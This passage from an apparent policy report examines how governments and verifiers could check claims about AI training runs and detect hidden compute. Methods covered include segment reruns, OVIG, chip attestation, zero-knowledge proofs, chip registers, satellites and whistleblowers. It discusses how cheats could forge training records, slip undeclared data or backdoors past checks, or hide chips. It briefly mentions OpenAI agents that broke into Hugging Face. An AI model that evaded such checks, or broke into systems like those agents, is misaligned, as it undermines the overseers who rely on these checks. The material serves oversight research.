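4. The prover supplies the starting checkpoint, data and code for those segments. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the segments.
5. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the prover saved.

The prover must not know in advance which segments the verifier will pick, or it could do only those honestly.

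Suppose the developer of the 116-day run saves 1,000 checkpoints, one every 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours). If 50 of the 1,000 segments are false and the verifier reruns 60, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is about

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

The 60 reruns use 6% of the run's compute, which costs about $33 million at $2 per chip-hour. The verifier would need about 6,000 chips of its own to keep pace with the training. If only 5 of the 1,000 segments are false, the chance of checking at least one of them falls to 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. To get back to 95%, the verifier would have to rerun about 450 segments, nearly half the run, even if it never picked the same segment twice.

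Shorter segments would make false training much easier to detect. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 seconds, the same amount of false training would fill 50 segments out of 10,000. The verifier could then rerun 600 segments, still 6% of the compute, and have a 95% chance of picking a false one. However, saving more checkpoints requires more storage. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 8 petabytes before counting the other data needed to resume training. A developer that cheated in one short burst would also still have falsified only a few segments.

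Deterring a developer that would gain 300 by cheating requires a penalty of about 316 if the chance of detection is 95%, but about 1,150 if it is 26%.

### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record of a training run would take at least as much work as training the model. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that other researchers soon found ways to do it with less work.

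A dishonest prover could pick "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or design the data so that each update pushes the weights where it wants them. Choi and colleagues block both tricks by computing the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data completely changes both, so the prover can't tailor the data to weights it doesn't yet know.

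They also found a test for invented checkpoints. A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so a genuine checkpoint should do best on data from the segment that has just ended. In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the verifier needed only 1% of the data to see this pattern. They estimate that the new tests add as little as 1.3% to the compute of a run, which is low enough to check every segment. The test exposed a record that combined two different runs, and another in which the forger had filled in missing checkpoints by averaging.

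This memorisation test can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy of that data to test. Choi and colleagues simulated undeclared data by adding extra text, or a smaller amount of computer code, to one segment. The memorisation test missed the additions, but the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and rerunning it exposed the mismatch. The verifier should therefore rerun suspicious segments as well as random ones. A developer could hide this movement by leaving out some of the declared data, but the memorisation test would then detect the omission.

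A modest amount of extra data in a few segments can still go undetected. Choi and colleagues warn that their method can't yet detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. This is the case in which 5 segments out of 1,000 are false, and it may be the most important one for safety.

The reruns also let the verifier see the developer's data, weights and code. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests doing the reruns in a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would keep only the hashes, and the developer would check that the cluster had no outside connection and no permanent storage.

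### When honest machines disagree

Two honest runs of the same segment rarely end with exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies accumulate over a segment. The verifier therefore has to allow for some difference, which a cheat could exploit.

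Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set this tolerance by experiment. In their setup, a customer pays an outside company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. The company trains the model, posts hashes of its checkpoints to a blockchain (a public record that is very hard to alter) and puts down a deposit. A committee then reruns some segments of the training, chosen using a random number that nobody could have predicted.

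The committee compares gradients, which describe how a batch of data would change each weight, because small manipulations show up more clearly in gradients than in weights. To measure how much gradients differ between honest runs, the team ran the same training on ten types of chip from NVIDIA and AMD, then set the tolerance at three times the largest differences. If every selected segment passes, the company gets its fee and its deposit back, so the deposit is a reducible cost in Quek's sense.

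Even without the tripling, the check rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments when the settings stayed the same. It detected every tested case of four kinds of cheating: skipping a tenth of a batch, reusing an old update, computing at lower precision and altering the input. An attacker who knew the tolerance and stayed within it tried to flip 100 of a language model's predictions, all close calls. The attacker flipped 86 with no check in place and none under OVIG.

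The team also tried the older method of measuring the distance between the two sets of weights. The attacker succeeded more often against it as segments got longer, from 13% of the time at 100 steps to every time at 2,000. A 100,000-step run cut into 1,000 segments has 100 steps in each, so the comparison method could matter as much as the number of reruns.

OVIG's perfect score applies only to segments that the committee reruns. In the recommended setup, the committee reruns 25 of 500 segments, so a company that cheated in one segment would escape detection 95% of the time. That audit added 14.3% to the cost of the computation. Auditing 1% of segments instead of 5% would add only 3.1%, but the company's deposit would have to rise from about $490 to about $2,440 to keep cheating unprofitable.

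The design also depends on a committee with an honest majority, an honestly measured tolerance and a company that cares mainly about money. It provides no privacy during an audit. These conditions are reasonable for a small fine-tuning job (the cost test used a run that trained 25 million parameters), but a frontier developer would not publish its data, and a deposit would not deter a government seeking decisive power.

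Alternatively, the developer could make its chips add in a fixed order, so that an honest rerun matches exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact reruns are much harder to achieve with some ways of splitting a larger model across chips.

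Chips also make occasional silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the 116-day run would have about 2,800 to 28,000 errors, or 3 to 28 in every segment. An exact comparison could reject nearly every honest segment, and a developer could pass off deliberate changes as faults. Nobody yet has a reliable test to tell the two apart.

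### Chips that sign what they did

The verifier would not need to repeat any of the training if the chips could report what they computed. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip or device about what it has computed or how it is configured. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for training. Secure boot ensures that the chip starts only with approved system software, and the chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read. During training, the software records the code, data and weights used and the weights produced, then signs the record with the key. The verifier can follow these signed records from the starting weights to the finished model. Because the records cover the whole run, a cheat in 5 segments would be detected.

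A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. A verifier could put its private test questions to a developer's private model, and both would see only the score. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the same hardware could confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. Customers of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* generally could not check this.

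All of this fails if somebody extracts the key, because whoever holds it can sign anything. Existing chips have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The threat is worse here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the party with a reason to cheat owns the chips and can work on them in private for months.

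Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion. The software must also detect weights or data that a developer has disguised, and stop the developer from deleting an inconvenient record. Attestation is therefore good evidence about a company that might cut corners, but much weaker evidence about a state that can afford to take chips apart.

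### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that certain data and code produced certain weights, without revealing any of them. The verifier would rely on the mathematics of the proof instead of the developer's chips.

Such proofs are already practical for some smaller tasks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a model's answer came from particular weights. Training is much harder to prove because it is long, often random and far more complex, and the prover has to track its state throughout (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, handled models with tens of millions of parameters. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a whole training run adds about 500,000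 times the cost of the training. At that rate, proving the 116-day run would cost about $278 trillion.

One response is to prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of a model. Its proofs fail if the developer used forbidden data, skipped an update or changed the settings. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues ignore the training process and prove how well the finished model does on text that an auditor chooses. In their benchmarks, proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and the time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. But a good score doesn't show how much compute the developer used or which data it left out.

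*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for frontier models that would address both the cost and the secrecy. It combines proofs with random sampling:

1. The developer publishes a single hash covering its private description of the training procedure, its data and its starting weights. It can add public promises, such as a maximum number of FLOP.
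2. It proves one complete training step on data that the auditor picks at random, which ties the hash to real work on real chips.
3. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Separate devices called network taps hash the traffic between groups of chips, so the developer can't invent a computation that never took place.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer recomputes that step and produces a proof that those numbers follow from the promised procedure and match the earlier hashes. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP, and fails if the total exceeds the promised maximum.

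The proof takes less computation because it checks a sample of the results instead of redoing the whole calculation. An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries would almost certainly notice an error that affected 1% of all entries, since the chance of missing it is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Noticing an error that affects fewer entries takes a larger sample.

For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, the paper estimates that the developer would pay $2 million to $10 million more, mostly to make its chips add in a fixed order. Proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Ten such proofs and more than 10,000 smaller ones would together cost about $326,000.

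Proving only that a run stayed below a compute limit would be cheaper still, at $15,000 to $25,000 by the paper's estimate. If a developer secretly used twice the declared data, each random check of the data would have a 50% chance of exposing it, so seven checks would expose it more than 99% of the time. Extra training steps would appear as extra traffic on the network taps.

These figures are mostly estimates for a system that nobody has built. The slowdown from a fixed order of addition was measured, but on a far smaller model. The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest, which is central to the design, is that nobody has yet given a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the step that computes how to change a model's weights) in the arithmetic that AI chips use. If that proves impractical, the design has to change. The paper forecasts a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months,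 or mid-2029. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word and are common at the frontier.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, group the ways of checking into six layers. A complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and using several would protect against one of them failing. The table also includes zero-knowledge proofs and OVIG, which are not among the six.

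| Method | What the verifier must trust | What could leak | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | The chip's design, its maker and its secret key | Little, if the features work | Cheap to run, but today's chips are probably breakable |
| 2. Network taps | The taps, and access to unencrypted traffic | Data passing between chips, if somebody has bugged a tap | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
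| 3. Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns | The sensors and a secure cluster for the reruns | Data, weights and code, unless they stay in a sealed cluster | 6% of compute for reruns in the example; equipment still to be built |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | That somebody who knows will speak | Whatever staff disclose | Cheap and nearly ready |
| 5. Staff interviews | That staff can't lie convincingly | Answers that stray beyond the agreed questions | Cheap and nearly ready |
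| 6. National intelligence | The intelligence agencies | Whatever the agencies find | In use, but hard for other countries to check |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training | The cryptography and the network taps | Very little | Estimated at 2–10% of training cost; about three years away |
| OVIG | A majority of the committee and the measured tolerance | All the audited data | 14.3% extra for a 5% audit; tested on small jobs |

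The verification methods that reveal the least confidential information are also the least developed. Scher and Thiergart expect most technical methods to need years of research, but think physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras don't need chips with built-in location verification. A developer or government that needs verification soon could therefore accept more intrusive inspections now and replace them with better technology later.

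Methods that rely on people need the least preparation, and a frontier run involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. At least one of them would probably know about a large deception. However, a careful cheat would tell as few people as possible, and AI systems are taking over more of the work.

Whistleblowers can also make up for weak technical checks. If reruns had a 26% chance of exposing a fraud and a whistleblower independently had a 50% chance, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 63%. But a cheat will look for the weakest point in the whole system, so even excellent checks on the declared run would achieve little if the developer could do the forbidden work on undeclared chips.

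### Proving that training paused

A pause is unusually hard to prove by rerunning segments. Suppose the developer must stop for three days at a checkpoint but secretly keeps training and completes about 26 segments. After the pause, it could hand over their hashes at the normal pace, as if it had just done the work. Every segment would pass a rerun, because only the dates are false.

The verifier could prevent this with a small extension of Choi and colleagues' method. When the pause ends, the verifier would publish a fresh random number, which the developer would have to use to set the order of the remaining data. Any segments trained secretly would have used the data in the wrong order, so they would be useless for the declared run. The same technique could support Anthropic's claim to have delayed its next model. If the starting weights depended on a random number that somebody else published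 in January, a later check could show that this run had not begun before then, but not when Anthropic had originally meant to start.

Neither check shows that the chips were idle, since the developer could have trained a different model on them. Baker and colleagues suggest detecting this through compute accounting, in which sensors measure the chips' power use and the verifier checks whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. If the chips served customers or ran safety tests during the pause, the developer would have to declare that work too. Power readings are too imprecise to reveal a small hidden job, but three days of training on 100,000 chips should be easy to detect.

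### Models that produce their own training data

Most of these methods work best for pretraining, because the developer can settle the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the data are the model's own attempts, which no one can hash beforehand because they don't exist yet. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest fixing the random seeds instead. The weights and a seed fully determine the model's attempts, so a verifier could regenerate them. But the rerun would have to match exactly, because a rounding difference that changes one word can change everything the model writes after it. Allowing for small numerical differences would not help.

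The verifier also has to check the rewards. This is easiest for mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is right. If another AI model gives the rewards, the developer has to prove how it trained that model as well.

Some training depends on human ratings, websites or laboratory results, which no one can regenerate from a seed. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study this problem for AI outputs instead of training. They prove that zero-knowledge proofs are impossible in general when a computation relies on such outside answers, even if the proof may take both parties far longer than the computation. The proofs become possible if each source cryptographically signs its answers. In training, the human raters or websites would have to sign everything the model learned from. Even then, a signature only identifies the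 source, which could be dishonest or controlled by the developer.

For now, the best way to check a reinforcement learning run is probably to rely on people with access to it. METR's project on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is an early example.

### A true record of an unsafe model

A developer could prove all five claims about a run and still have trained a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that even when a verifier is certain a developer followed a rule, such as a FLOP limit, someone still has to show that the rule prevents the harm. Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities or goals from its training data. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could still have done so if a verifier had confirmed every step of their training.

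Claims about excluded data have a similar gap. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer could prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, had flagged less than a certain share of its data as dangerous. The proof would be only as reliable as the classifier. A model might also learn something dangerous from thousands of individually harmless documents, which even a perfect classifier would not flag.

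A reliable training record makes safety tests more useful. Testers know that they have the right weights, and if they can see the training data, they can look for the abilities it would most likely produce. For example, an evaluator who found a large collection of software exploits in the data would know to spend more time testing for cyberattack abilities. But she could not learn from the record what a more skilled attacker would get the model to do.

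## Checking that no undeclared training run took place

A developer could hand over a perfect record of its 116-day run and train another model in a different building. Reruns, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs would not reveal the second run, because they all check something the developer has declared. To rule out a second run, the verifier would have to show that no undeclared run took place anywhere.

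Baker and colleagues divide the claim that no undeclared training run took place into two parts. The verifier has to account for nearly all the computing at known data centres and show that nobody has hidden ones, including small collections of chips that add up to a large one. A cheat could do half of a forbidden run at a known site and half at a hidden one, so they suggest making each check sensitive to half the amount of computing that matters.

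A search that finds nothing is more informative if it had a high chance of finding a site that existed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret site. If a search with an 80% chance of finding such a site finds nothing, the probability falls to about 5%. If the search had only a 30% chance, the probability falls only to about 15%.

### Ten methods and whose help they need

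*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to look for forbidden data centres and training runs. A government can use the first five without the suspected state's consent. The next three require that state to admit inspectors, and the last two require chip makers to change their products.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
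| Remote sensing, such as satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Small or concealed sites |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know | Few people may know |
| Energy monitoring | Large, steady power use | Other industries use power in the same way |
| Customs data | Chip imports beyond what declared sites need | Chips made at home |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buyers can hide behind other companies |
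| Data-centre inspections | The number and type of chips, and their logs | Inspectors must know the site exists |
| Chip-factory inspections | How many chips a factory can make, and which kinds | Undeclared factories |
| AI-developer inspections | Code, documents, what staff say | Work done in another organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Roughly where each chip is | Tampering, and older chips without the feature |
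| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses as they happen | The same |

Most of these methods have precedents. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces, and the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks where exported military equipment ends up. For chip-based reporting, Wasil and colleagues point to graphics cards that NVIDIA designed to detect when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners eventually got round that restriction, which shows that this method can be circumvented. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because a stolen chip emits no radiation and looks like any other computer from a distance.

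### Counting chips

It is much harder to make chips in secret than to build a data centre in secret. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and, at the end of its life, confirm that its owner had destroyed it.

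Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that countries declare their AI data centres and keep a register of the chips inside. Inspectors would check that a random sample of the registered chips is present and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. To find chips that nobody registered, the verifier has to compare the register with production and sales records, because the sample covers only registered chips.

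A small error in this comparison matters a great deal. Suppose that a census of one million chips misses 1% of them, or 10,000. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, together they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

A census that is 99% complete can't by itself support a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, because the missing chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a full year. The table shows how few chips would be enough to break other limits.

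| Largest permitted run | Hidden chips that could reach it in a year | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 32 | 0.003% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 320 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 32,000 | 3% |

This range is realistic, judging by the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Of the four that name a limit, one would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. On these figures, a register of a million chips could support the highest limit with an error of up to about 3%, but it would have to be almost perfect to support the lowest.

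The calculation assumes that one actor holds all the missing chips and can make them work together. In practice many would be broken, in transit or scattered among hundreds of owners. But a verifier who knows only that 10,000 chips are missing can't tell bad bookkeeping from a secret cluster.

Actual records are far less than 99% complete. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million untraced. If one actor held them all, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under 12 days. That is a very loose upper bound, and governments that could demand sales records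 would do better than researchers using public sources. Less is known about where the chips are than about who owns them, as Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

If inspectors tracked all new chip production, the stock of hidden chips could not grow and would slowly wear out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly when an agreement begins. Secret factories could add to the hidden stock, but the pair consider such a factory infeasible today for frontier chips.

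Inspectors could also use a chip's response times to estimate its location. Several servers around the world would send the chip a signal, and the time it took to respond would show roughly how far it was from each server. This works only while the chip is online, and, as with attestation, someone who extracted its secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. A chip that stopped responding would arouse suspicion, but inspectors would still have to find it.

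### Looking from outside

The 10,000 chips missing from the census would draw about 10 megawatts, and a site of that size is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. The site is recognisable by its cooling equipment, because a building that small would rarely have a row of cooling towers. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

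Satellite monitoring couldn't enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if nobody tried to hide. A site with 1,000 chips can perform that much computation in 116 days, and its cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. An installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. If somebody does try to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten believe that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. It is also hard to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one by satellite.

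Electricity records can help detect undeclared training, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has counted 137 such mines in the United States). A utility can see a 10-megawatt load but can't tell whether it comes from AI. A 100-chip cluster draws about as much power as any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

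Some people worry that a state could avoid these checks by putting its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines this for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. At about 35 metres, the depth of today's commercial underwater sites, the sea's natural temperature changes would usually hide the cluster's heat. Microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, usually inside the state's territorial waters, and the hum of its transformers resembles that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

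Building the site would be much harder to hide. Its hull would take similar skills to a full-sized submarine's, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build those. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cables. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building than at sea. Their study also shows that verifiers should watch for construction and deliveries, because a finished undersea site gives off few signs.

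### Telling training from ordinary use

Many AI chips run finished models for customers, which researchers call inference. The same chips can usually train models too. A company that says it uses its chips only for inference is therefore making another negative claim, that it does no training at a site everyone can see.

Training and inference differ in how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips each calculate changes to the weights and have to combine their results every few seconds. In inference, a small group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and sends out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to restrict what chips can do. Operators would divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else.

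For example, over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second, it would take 22 hours to send one full set of changes to a 400-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 800 gigabytes. The same connection could carry more than a million words of text per second, which is probably more than 128 chips running such a model would produce. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing the company's code. But a limit this strict might prevent the chips from serving images or video.

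Limits on communication would also be less effective against reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week's investigation, argues that they might not slow it much, because a large part of it is inference. This is a serious objection because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Verifiers could also monitor the chips' power use, which follows different patterns in training and inference. This check is easy to fool by itself, because a developer could disguise training as inference if it accepted somewhat slower training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first read the code of an approved job and record its power pattern, then check later that the pattern hasn't changed. Baker and colleagues consider such broad classification useful only as a supplement, because it is too coarse to check detailed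 rules.

They put more weight on compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre declares with the work its chips could have done. This is difficult because the verifier may not know how efficiently the chips ran. In the 116-day run, 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ useful operations per second account for exactly the declared 10²⁷ FLOP. If the developer had secretly made its software 10% more efficient, it could have done the declared run and another 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. A verifier could guard against this by assuming very high efficiency, but an honest developer with worse software would then seem to have hidden something. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such developers improve their software. Accounting can therefore exclude a hidden run as large as the declared one, but probably not one a tenth of the size.

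Chips that could run models but not train them would avoid much of this difficulty. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update of Scher and Thiergart's work, notes a growing market for chips specialised for inference. It warns that a determined state might still train models on them, so designers would have to block training deliberately.

### People who know

A whistleblower can reveal a hidden site, or a hidden run at a known one, even if it can't be detected by observing the chips from outside. But people will only come forward if they can reach the verifier safely and have something useful to say. Baker and colleagues propose that every relevant employee visit the verifier's office regularly, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could privately check their employer's declarations. Someone who had never heard of a secret project might still notice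 that a declaration left out chips she had installed.

Rewards and protection from reprisals would also encourage people to report undeclared training runs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million. A state could offer asylum to people who report a foreign programme, since they might not be able to go home.

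A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people are involved. Suppose that each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will do so is 95% with 300 insiders, but only 18% with 20. The real chances are probably lower, because a cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI to refuse to help with violations and to report them as it takes over more of the engineering, though somebody could remove that training. People would probably still have to build the site and replace broken parts.

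Intelligence agencies can look for the same people without the suspected state's help, and can also intercept communications. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on them.

### Why compute limits weaken over time

A limit on FLOP is useful only while it takes a lot of computing to build a dangerous model. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a model that once took 10²⁶, and a cheating developer could train it in 116 days with 1,250 hidden chips instead of 10,000. A limit still set at 10²⁶ would then allow the models it was meant to prevent. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to find sites far too small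 for satellites to recognise.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first method to reach what they call its enforcement breaking point, the level at which it stops working. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones become more expensive as the compute limit falls, but they don't suddenly fail. Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences against what those models can do.

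Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could together do the work of the 10,000-chip cluster, and none would stand out in overhead images. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres. That would be an enormous job, since one estimate puts the number of data centres above 100 kilowatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Counting chips is more robust, because 10,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the register wherever they are. Spreading chips across sites also requires more staff, any of whom might reveal the training run.

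The third weakness is that a model can become more capable after its main training run. Further training takes much less computation, and one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for it. A hundred chips, enough to fill that 12-metre container, would reach this limit in under 12 days. A register of millions of chips is unlikely to be accurate enough to show that a hundred are missing. A verifier would have to control the models instead, by keeping their weights in a few secure data centres and monitoring every copy, which can't work for models whose weights are already public.

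These numbers suggest that governments could check a limit of around 10²⁷ FLOP with a good but imperfect chip register, supported by satellites and whistleblowers. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP or below, they would need a nearly complete register, and they would have little chance of finding unregistered chips from outside.

### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree about how soon these checks could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could begin with human inspectors and simple methods. Inspectors would work alongside staff at AI companies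 and data centres, question them, examine the hardware and use AI agents to search company records.

Harack and colleagues are partly answering a different question from AI Frontiers. They deliberately assume the hardest conditions: efficient training across many sites, rapid progress in algorithms, and military and intelligence uses that states must be able to keep secret while proving that they follow the rules. The inspectors that AI Frontiers describes would see far more and could make a secret run at a known company very difficult. They would not find a site that nobody had told them about, and governments may refuse to let them into classified sites.

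Scher and Thiergart's estimates lie between these positions. The table compares their judgements with those of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and custody checks | A register is feasible within a year | Could rule out large hidden clusters, but older chips are a challenge |
| Satellite images | Feasible within a year, but not reliable enough to depend on | A supplement only |
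| Network limits and other outside measurements | Network limits are promising; most other measurements are easy to fool | Broad classification is a supplement only |
| Whistleblowers | Likely to be effective | Nearly ready, but reliability is unclear |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years | Today's chips are probably not secure enough |

The studies agree more about satellites than about whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues had called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, but the later studies give it a smaller role. Scher and Thiergart rely on whistleblowers' strong record in other industries, while Baker and colleagues worry that a determined state could limit how many people know about the work. Neither judgement has been tested against a government hiding an AI programme.

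The time estimates also hold only if somebody does the work. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure location tracking was at least two years away. In March 2026, MIRI still listed better tamper protection as something engineers had to develop.

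## Verification between rival states

Better tamper protection alone would not persuade a government to let a rival check its chips, because a check can reveal much more than whether the government has kept its word. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from the work of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. They argue that a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can expose the adversary's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem, known as the transparency-security trade-off, is most severe when observation from outside isn't enough and inspectors would have to enter buildings where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

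How severe the problem is also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed in place and hard to mistake for anything else, so a rival can count them from above. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing international inspectorate. Daley attributes this both to the technology and to negotiators' disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, which the technology made harder to settle.

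AI computing lies between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips needs power and cooling on an industrial scale, which makes it easier to find than a fermenter. But the same cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To confirm that one training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The monitor could also use the answers to work out how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work.

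### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this trade-off in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but they could also spy while there. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

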